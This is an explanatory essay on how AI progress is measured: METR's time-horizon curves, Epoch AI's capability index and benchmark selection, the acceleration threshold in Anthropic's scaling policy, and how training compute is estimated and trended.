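All 26 AI systems share the same curve and β. In a more elaborate version, each of the 228 tasks also has its own difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to have similar difficulties. This version accounts for repeated attempts often giving the same result. In METR's data, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

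Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, leaving out one group at a time and predicting its results from the others. They compared these predictions with those of a version of METR's formula in which every AI has the same β, which Barry had found to be the best of his alternatives at predicting unseen results. Their models did better on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, although the difference was inconclusive for most individual systems.

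Because *f* is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement may be enough to raise a model's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes. That rise is nearly two doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's original pace. Nguyen and Fithian found that the gap between two such models was much smaller than other jumps on the chart, whichever task length they used to compare them.

Errors in the human times might explain some of the flatness. The flat part covers only a 15-fold range of task lengths, and the time from a single attempt is often off by a factor of two or three, so METR could easily have put tasks in this range in the wrong order. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the flat part, because the times for longer tasks are also noisy and the curve is steep there.

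The flat stretch also helps explain why METR's published horizons almost match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which have no unit. An ability score depends on a model's results across the whole suite, from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take many hours. Most of that range is close to METR's straight line, and METR's formula averages over the flat part.

The chart's regular steps are therefore a fair guide to ability as these tasks measure it, but its labels in minutes are unreliable in the middle. The corrected horizons are better for accurate human times, and on them models can be expected to cross the range from 2 to 30 minutes quickly. This range covers much of the period just before the apparent acceleration, since GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024.

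Their approval of METR's data is conditional. They list five questions for anyone who measures AI by human time or a similar yardstick, and they test two of them. They find that human time strongly predicts AI success on the suite as a whole, but that equal steps in human time don't keep the same meaning between 2 and 30 minutes. They assume favourable answers to the other three, including that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured human time well. Witkin's and ErnestScribbler's criticisms are mostly about that last assumption.

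### What better baselines would show

METR could resolve part of the dispute by releasing the data ErnestScribbler has requested to check whether stronger baseliners attempted harder tasks. This would presumably require an anonymized record of who attempted which tasks, including the failures and the reasons for them. Researchers could then estimate each person's skill and each task's difficulty together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did for AI systems. If the people who attempted the long tasks were no more skilled than the rest, this possible bias would no longer be a serious concern.

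For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR could recruit people whose skill it had already measured and have each of them attempt both short and long tasks. Someone who works twice as fast as average would do so on both, so the ratio between the two times would be unaffected. Paying a fixed fee for each completed task, with a bonus for speed, would also test Witkin's claim that hourly pay slowed people down.

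Collecting the missing human baselines for the current suite looks affordable. Four attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured human times would take at least 832 hours, about a third of the time METR recorded for its original paper. At the pay rates Witkin cites, including bonuses, that would cost between about $62,000 and $208,000, though recruitment and failed attempts would cost extra. These baselines would show whether METR's time estimates for the tasks are too long, and so how much of the acceleration since 2024 is real.

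This check takes more human time as models improve. Four people each attempting one task that takes a working month would need 668 hours in total, more than a quarter of the time METR recorded for all the tasks in its original paper. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 are estimates.

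## Whether a composite index measures capability in equal steps

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, needs no human baselines. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Examiners use the method to compare students who sat different exams, and Epoch AI uses it to compare AI models that took different tests.

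Epoch AI states in its FAQ that the ECI's scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. If so, the ECI is an interval scale, and anyone can use it to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and the results bear on whether it has reached one of its safety thresholds.

### From benchmark scores to one number

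Epoch AI gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, the machine learning test WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles.

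| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 more clearly, but models also outgrow it sooner.

Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to put the two on the same scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the old one has a difficulty of 130. Model A takes only the old one and scores 27%, which puts its ability at 120. Model B scores 73% on the old one, which puts its ability at 140, and 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 150. Model C takes only the new one and scores 50%, which puts its ability at 150. C is therefore 30 points above A, although they never took the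 same test.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, using scores from many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It left out models with three or fewer scores, because a model tested on few benchmarks does little to connect them. The current index requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Neither version uses release dates, so the method doesn't build a trend over time into the capability estimates.

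The formula leaves the units open. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predicted scores, and neither would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI settles this by pinning Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (*C* of GPT-5 − *C* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the 2025 paper, raw capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. Those figures would put GPT-4 at 125 on the new scale. The two pinned models have no margin of error, so the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them.

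Pinning two other models would change every number on the chart, but a gap twice as large as another would still be twice as large, just as when temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The choice of pinned models therefore can't make progress seem to speed up or slow down. Whether the steps are equal depends on the S-shaped curve and the benchmarks.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

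Epoch AI's staff decide which benchmarks to include. They look for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that the best models don't already score close to the maximum. They need scores that run from 0 to 1, so they exclude rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as WebDev Arena. Some results come from Epoch AI's own tests, some from independent leaderboards, and some, particularly for older benchmarks, from the companies that built the models.

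Companies may report only their best results. Epoch AI says its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because their results are published however well a model performs. It also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do so more aggressively. If so, the gap between open models and the leading closed ones is larger than the index shows.

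The formula estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, but Epoch AI's staff decide what general capability includes. They publish separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, while the cybersecurity index adds many that the general index leaves out. A model that improved only at hacking would therefore rise much further on the cybersecurity index than on the general one. AI companies also have some influence over the selection, because a benchmark is more likely to qualify as "widely used" if they already report results on it.

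### How the curve sets the steps

Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, says the ECI's intervals come entirely from its S-shaped (logistic) curve. On this curve, a model that improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark gains one unit, and a model that improves from 50% to 88% gains two. The second improvement counts as twice as large because of the curve, and no experiment showed that it was.

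The table compares the capability gains that three curves imply for the same scores, counting the rise from 27% to 50% as 1 on each curve. The cumulative normal curve comes from the bell curve. On the straight line, capability rises in proportion to the score until the score reaches 100%.

| Curve | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (used for the ECI) | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
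| Cumulative normal | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The curves nearly match for middle scores but differ by a factor of more than four for top scores. Scores near the top are also the least informative. On the logistic curve, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated capability about five times as far at a score of 95% as at 50%. Epoch AI's rule about scores between 10% and 90% helps, but models that qualify also keep their scores outside that range.

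Data can sometimes show which curve fits better, as happened in chess. Lewis explains that chess ratings originally used the normal curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted, so the logistic curve replaced it. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar test. Ho and colleagues found that the logistic curve and a clipped straight line fitted almost equally well, with R² values of about 0.864 and 0.868.

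Lewis concedes that this problem is relatively minor. A different curve might change the gap between two similar models, such as Gemini 3 and 3.1, but the overall shape of the chart would stay much the same. This makes sense because most models have several scores in the middle range, where the curves agree.

Ho and colleagues assume that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve as capability increases, partly because scores generally follow one over time. But if scores also follow a logistic curve over time, capability has to rise in a straight line over time. The steady progress they found is therefore partly a consequence of their assumption. But the assumption didn't guarantee that result, because they also had to join many benchmarks together, and the combined line could have bent where one benchmark took over from another.

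Ho and colleagues also compared their steps with people's impressions. By their estimates, GPT-5 was possibly twice as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. They suggested that people saw the improvement in small stages, because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for the oldest models rest on sparse data. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the formula determines the size of the steps, which was never likely to match people's impressions. The mismatch is a problem for Epoch AI's claim about equally impressive steps, since comparing the steps with people's impressions is the obvious way to test it. The current index starts in 2023, so it no longer includes GPT-3.

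### Tests aimed at current models

Lewis considers benchmark design a more serious problem than the choice of curve, because benchmark makers design tests for the level current models have reached. If AI progress were stalling, but each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and separated models more finely, scores on the newest benchmarks would keep climbing and progress might appear steady.

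Epoch AI's formula can correct for this by estimating how finely each benchmark separates models, but Lewis points out that the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. On every benchmark, a rise from 22% to 37% would have to represent as much progress as a rise from 88% to 95%, which he doubts. Without that assumption, the scores show only the order of the models.

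Because the slopes vary, a point on the index also has no fixed meaning in terms of test results. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. If every benchmark had the same slope, the factor would be constant and the index would have a real unit. Statisticians call a model with equal slopes a Rasch model. Epoch AI would have to discard many benchmarks to use one, and Lewis thinks the result would still measure the wrong thing, the ability to answer benchmark questions.

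Exam boards have the same difficulty when they join easier and harder tests to measure children's progress over many school years. Lewis notes that this progress can seem to speed up or slow down as children get older, depending on the statistical method. Epoch AI has less data than exam boards do. An exam question bank may contain hundreds of items that thousands of people have answered, while the ECI treats each of its roughly 50 benchmarks as a single item and covers about 200 models.

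### More than one kind of ability

A single index also assumes that a model that does better on one kind of test will do better on the others, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that companies train their models for different strengths. Epoch AI has since described a second dimension in benchmark scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models.

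A single index works even less well when it includes people. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking fits both results. In 2026, researchers extended the ECI by scoring each test-taker on four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering (mostly older tests that models have outgrown). The leading models had probably passed every group of people on the scientific scale, including committees of experts, but experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

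The version with four abilities was much better than a single index at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. It also needed more assumptions, because they had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, too few to produce one stable answer. They assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that newer models in a family tend to improve on older ones. The second assumption builds some expected progress into the scores, which Epoch AI's index doesn't do. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

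Other evidence suggests that models' abilities are closely related. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test the benchmarks' construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they are said to measure. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. A statistical model with one shared ability also predicted answers to individual questions about as well as one that treated reasoning and knowledge separately.

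This supports combining capability benchmarks into one index, but it leaves open what that index measures. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than its intended subject did. Their analysis didn't separate out a general ability that might drive performance on all the tests, and they left out multi-turn tasks, so the study doesn't cover the long agent tasks in which recent models have improved. They also compared the models' rankings on different benchmarks. Strong agreement between rankings is evidence for a common ordering of models, but it can't show that the steps between models are equal.

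If there are several kinds of ability, the choice of benchmarks can make progress appear to speed up. In Lewis's example, adding many difficult coding benchmarks to an index lifts a leading model that is particularly good at coding, as Anthropic's models are, above the earlier trend.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic reports its version of the index, the AECI, in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above that line, while Claude Mythos Preview, which came out earlier, was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 didn't affect Anthropic's estimate of how much progress has sped up, because the estimate includes only models that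 set a new record.

The estimate is a ratio of slopes. In its simplest form, an analyst fits one line to the record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier. If the earlier slope is 13.6 points a year and the later one is 26, progress is about 1.9 times as fast.

When the later period has few models, a single score can change the result considerably. Suppose the later line is fitted to three models released six months apart, where the second scores 13 points above the first and the third 26 points above it. The slope is 26 points a year. If the last model had scored 5 points lower, the slope would be 21 and the ratio about 1.5.

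Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and that a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. In its November 2026 report, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate included models Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

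Unreleased models have no release date, so analysts need another convention for dating them. If a company usually releases a model two months after it finishes training, an analyst who used training dates for internal models and release dates for public ones would make the later line too steep. Dating all the models the same way would avoid this.

### A threshold of twice the pace

The ratio matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold in the July 2026 version. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if it is plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than computing power or other inputs.

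In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

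In early November, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks it already has. The differences among 1.9, 1.97 and 2 are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

The result also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average. If the average was 13.6 points a year but the company had sustained 15 for a while, a later pace of 26 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but 1.7 times the fastest sustained rate. Someone also has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

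METR based its judgement on the index, Anthropic's records of staff numbers, computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR's staff didn't all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full reply.

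Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were right, that twelvefold gain only doubled the pace of progress. Either the employees overestimated how much AI helped them, or most of the extra work didn't lead to better models.

### Faster growth in other inputs

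Anthropic could also have sped up because it put more into research. A company can hire more people, buy more training data or give its researchers more computing power for experiments, and its models may then improve faster even if AI tools contribute little. These inputs were presumably growing before October 2025 too, so to explain the change, they would have had to start growing faster or become more effective.

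METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, but with significant uncertainty, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 1.9 figure covers the whole period since October 2025, so it can't measure only AI's contribution.

Suppose progress became 1.9 times as fast, and that this figure is the effect of AI multiplied by the effect of everything else. AI accounts for more than half of the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, only if AI alone made progress more than 1.38 times as fast, because 1.38 × 1.38 is about 1.9. If extra staff, data and experiments alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI would have made it only about 1.27 times as fast. METR could compare these possibilities using the company's records, but outsiders can't.

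### The same results on another scale

Even a complete account of Anthropic's inputs would not show whether its progress doubled. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 0, 1 and 2, which is a constant pace. Replacing each score *x* with 2^*x* gives 1, 2 and 4, so the pace doubles although the models' order hasn't changed. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the company would meet the first condition on the new scale but not on the original.

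Reported results can be rescaled in the same way. METR found that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as it had in the previous two years. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that is about 27 points in each period. The table compares the pace on the index with the pace on two other scales that rank the models in the same order.

| Scale | Gain, October 2023 to October 2025 | Gain, October 2025 to October 2026 | Speed-up |
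|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the index | 27 | 27 | 2 times |
| Points gained after October 2025 count half | 27 | 13.5 | None |
| Task length, doubling every 5 points | From 1 to 42 | From 42 to about 1,800 | More than 80 times |

The last row uses the rate at which the ECI and METR's time horizon moved together when Epoch AI launched the index, and it assumes that the same rate holds for Anthropic's version. Hours have a firmer unit than index points because they are on a ratio scale, but they give the less believable answer, that Anthropic is progressing 80 times as fast as before. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the slopes once a scale is chosen, not the uncertainty about which scale to use.

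The second row requires a distortion large enough that points above Anthropic's October 2025 level are worth only half as much as points below it. If Lewis is right that the choice of curve affects only the details, that choice probably wouldn't produce so large a distortion. A shift in the benchmarks towards the strengths of recent models could distort the scale more, especially at the top, where few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the models.

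Epoch AI could test part of this by comparing companies. If points above a certain level represent smaller gains in capability, that should be true for every company's models. If another developer's scores passed through the same range without starting to rise faster, a distorted scale couldn't explain why Anthropic's did, unless the benchmarks particularly favoured Claude models. The comparison would show whether Anthropic had sped up relative to the other developer, but not whether its rate of progress had doubled.

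### Outcomes that rise evenly with the index

Some measures of progress don't require equal steps. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, can be measured by recording how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Only the order of the models matters, because researchers need to know only when a model has reached that level. If the computing power required used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, progress in efficiency is twice as fast on any scale. METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on efficiency, though the public can't check it. Measuring efficiency would cover only one part of progress, since a company can also improve its models by finding new ways to use more computing power.

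For capability as a whole, the best evidence would be an outcome outside the benchmarks that rises evenly with the index. Researchers could measure, for instance, how many hours of corrections each of Anthropic's models up to October 2025 saves an engineer on a fixed set of real projects. If every 10 points had saved about the same number of hours, they could predict the savings from the newer models before measuring them. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the steps are equal for that kind of work. If the newer models saved only half as many hours per 10 points, Anthropic's pace on the index would have doubled while its pace on real projects stayed the same.

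The AI Futures Project's finding that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points is some evidence of equal steps, but revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and competition. Because revenue rises by equal multiples, it supports equal steps only if we assume that going from $1 billion to $10 billion is as large an advance as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. Measuring the hours that models save engineers would avoid that problem, because every hour is the same length. But an engineer can't save more hours than a project takes, so the projects would have to get longer as the models improved, and researchers would again have to decide how to link results from the old projects to results from the new ones.

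## Which models and which computation enter the compute trend

Training compute seems to avoid the problem of unequal steps because it is on a ratio scale. OpenAI gave a similar reason for tracking it in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, calling compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms. But Epoch AI still has to decide which models belong on its chart and which of a developer's computations count as training.

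### How a model gets into the database

Jaime Sevilla recalls in episode 37 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2024) that the database began when he and Pablo Villalobos listed about a hundred important machine learning papers and the resources used for each model. By late November 2026 it contained 3,731 models.

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to machine learning, if it learns instead of following fixed rules, and if someone trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early neural learning machine, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on the same kind of system doesn't, because its author reported no trained model. Epoch AI sorts the models into overlapping groups, and most of its published trends use one of these groups instead of the whole database.

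| Group | Rule | Models, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented, able to learn, and trained | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets one of five grounds, or staff judge it equally notable | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | At least 10^23 FLOP of training compute | 521, including some that only may have reached it |
| Frontier | Among the top models by training compute when released | 138 |

A model can be notable because its paper has more than 5,000 citations (the threshold used to be 1,000) or because it has more than a million monthly users. It can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. State-of-the-art performance and historical significance are the other two criteria.

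Some of these grounds depend on other people's conventions. Epoch AI usually judges whether a model was state of the art by its score on a recognized benchmark, and 100 citations can be enough for a benchmark to be recognized. A test's popularity can therefore affect which models count towards a trend in computation. The cost threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model cost $500 million, a new one would need to cost $5 million to qualify on that ground, although $1 million was enough when all models were cheaper.

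The frontier rule involves less judgement, but Epoch AI states it inconsistently, using the top ten in its overview of the database and the top five in its guide to the database's fields. Either way, a model needs a compute figure to qualify, and Epoch AI has one for only 1,429 of the models in its database, or 38%. If a developer publishes nothing about a large training run, the model can therefore be missing from the trend even though Epoch AI never decided to exclude it.

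### Estimating what developers don't publish

When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI mainly uses two methods. The first counts the operations that a model's design and data require. For transformers, the design behind most current language models, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model is trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more, for a total of six. Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so this method gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

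The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilization, which is the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours for the same model, on chips that can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates from the two methods differ by about 9%. OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012, differed by about 7%.

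Utilization is the weakest part of the second method, because Epoch AI has a figure for only 63 models. A guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for others, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. For Llama 2-70B, the 30–50% range gives an estimate of 5.8 × 10^23 to 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

For the most secretive developers, Epoch AI sometimes uses a third method, which estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits curves relating scores to compute for models where it knows both, then applies them to the model in question. This is reasonable as a last resort, but it assumes the relationship between compute and ability that many people use compute charts to study, so Epoch AI warns users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks and compute are related.

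Epoch AI gives each record a confidence class, which corresponds to a 90% confidence interval around the estimate. The last column of the table shows how long a trend that grows fivefold a year would take to grow by each margin of error.

| Class | Margin either way | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 times | 17 months |
| Speculative | About 30 times | 25 months |

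GPT-4, one of the most important points on the chart, is in the Speculative class. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time. A 30-fold margin in either direction gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors in the compute estimates for individual models largely cancel out if they are random and there are many models. But developers have published the least about some recent large models, and a shared error in their estimates would change the slope because these models are at the end of the trend line. Suppose the compute of the largest models appears to have grown fivefold a year for four years, or 625-fold overall. If Epoch AI overestimated the compute of the last ones by a factor of three, the true growth was about 208-fold, or 3.8-fold a year.

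The kind of operation being counted has also changed over the years. Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, which are more precise and take more work. According to Epoch AI, the adoption of less precise formats improved the energy efficiency of training about eightfold in ten years. Discounting operations in that proportion would reduce growth from 5 times a year to about 4 and lengthen the doubling time from 5.2 months to 5.9. There is a sensible case for counting all operations equally, since models trained with less precise ones perform well, but that case is based on how useful the operations are rather than how much work they take.

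### Why two groups found different doubling times

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues who later founded or joined Epoch AI, found slower growth. It covered 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and estimated a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010 and 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. For a separate group of very large models, which began to appear in late 2015, the doubling time was 9.9 months.

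OpenAI chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Picking a few exceptional models does little to explain its steeper trend. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their larger dataset to roughly OpenAI's period, September 2012 to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The years and the grouping mattered much more than the size of the sample.

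| Period | All models | Regular models | Very large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from late 2015) |

In the first column, growth is slower over the whole period than in either half because the lines fitted to the two halves don't meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. A few very large models raised the end of the first line, and many smaller ones followed over the next few years.

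Two of these models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had an especially large effect on the trend. DeepMind built both in 2017 to play the board game Go, and they used far more computation than any earlier model. They made the line steeper on OpenAI's 2018 chart because they were near the end, but they make recent growth look slower on charts that run into the 2020s, where they are near the middle. Lyzhov calculated in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten.

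Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of the same data. A single trend might have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI might have mixed together two trends, one of them from a few rich companies whose projects were on a scale that others couldn't afford. They preferred the second reading because it predicted the years after 2017 better and because the large projects reflected a sharp change in funding. They cited an estimated cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

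They grouped the models partly by eye, first deciding which looked exceptionally large and then setting a statistical threshold that selected them. They disclosed this and tested other thresholds, which gave doubling times of 10.3 to 11.6 months for the large models. The result didn't depend much on the exact threshold, but the tests couldn't show that there were two kinds of model, and the researchers wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

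### From exceptional models to a running top ten

In 2024 Epoch AI replaced this definition with the running top ten, which is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 3.7 times a year under the old definition of large models and 5.3 times a year under the new one. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 700 at the first rate and about 4,200 at the second.

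The size of the group, by contrast, makes almost no difference. Epoch AI tried every version of the rule from the top 5 to the top 20, and growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. But a different kind of rule gives a noticeably different growth rate, so this test alone doesn't show that the trend is independent of the definition. Epoch AI reported both results, with the effect of the old rule in a footnote.

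The growth estimate still depended on whether the Go-playing systems were included. Frontier compute had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since about 2018 with them, and 4.2 without them. Epoch AI excluded them from its preferred estimate as "non-central examples of modern machine learning". They had learned through intensive reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and had used most of their compute to simulate games that generated data.

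That was a fair description of the field in 2024, but it is now a poor reason for exclusion. Developers of language models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts at problems and learns from the results. A rule that excludes systems for spending most of their compute generating experience could one day exclude some leading language models. Epoch AI could still exclude the Go systems for playing only one game, but it would need to give that as its reason.

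Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year fits later models. Epoch AI extended that growth from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, to December 2023 and got 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model. It estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took 5 × 10^25. This fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the growth rate came partly from the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates predict between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2023, a wide range that probably included the true figure.

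Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, currently gives a headline growth rate for training compute of 5× per year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. This rate covers language models in the top five by training compute. For notable models of every kind since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4× per year.

### What counts as training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before and during both stages, researchers run experiments to find out what works, and they may use one model to write training data for another.

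Epoch AI's compute figure for a model is supposed to include pre-training and fine-tuning, which broadly means further training of an existing model. It excludes experiments. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers often train a system several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report the compute this takes, so they counted only the final run. The database has a separate field for fine-tuning compute, which is filled in for 260 models, or 7% of the total.

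Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute totals used to make little difference. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, new methods made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result of spending $200 million and $2 million under the old methods.

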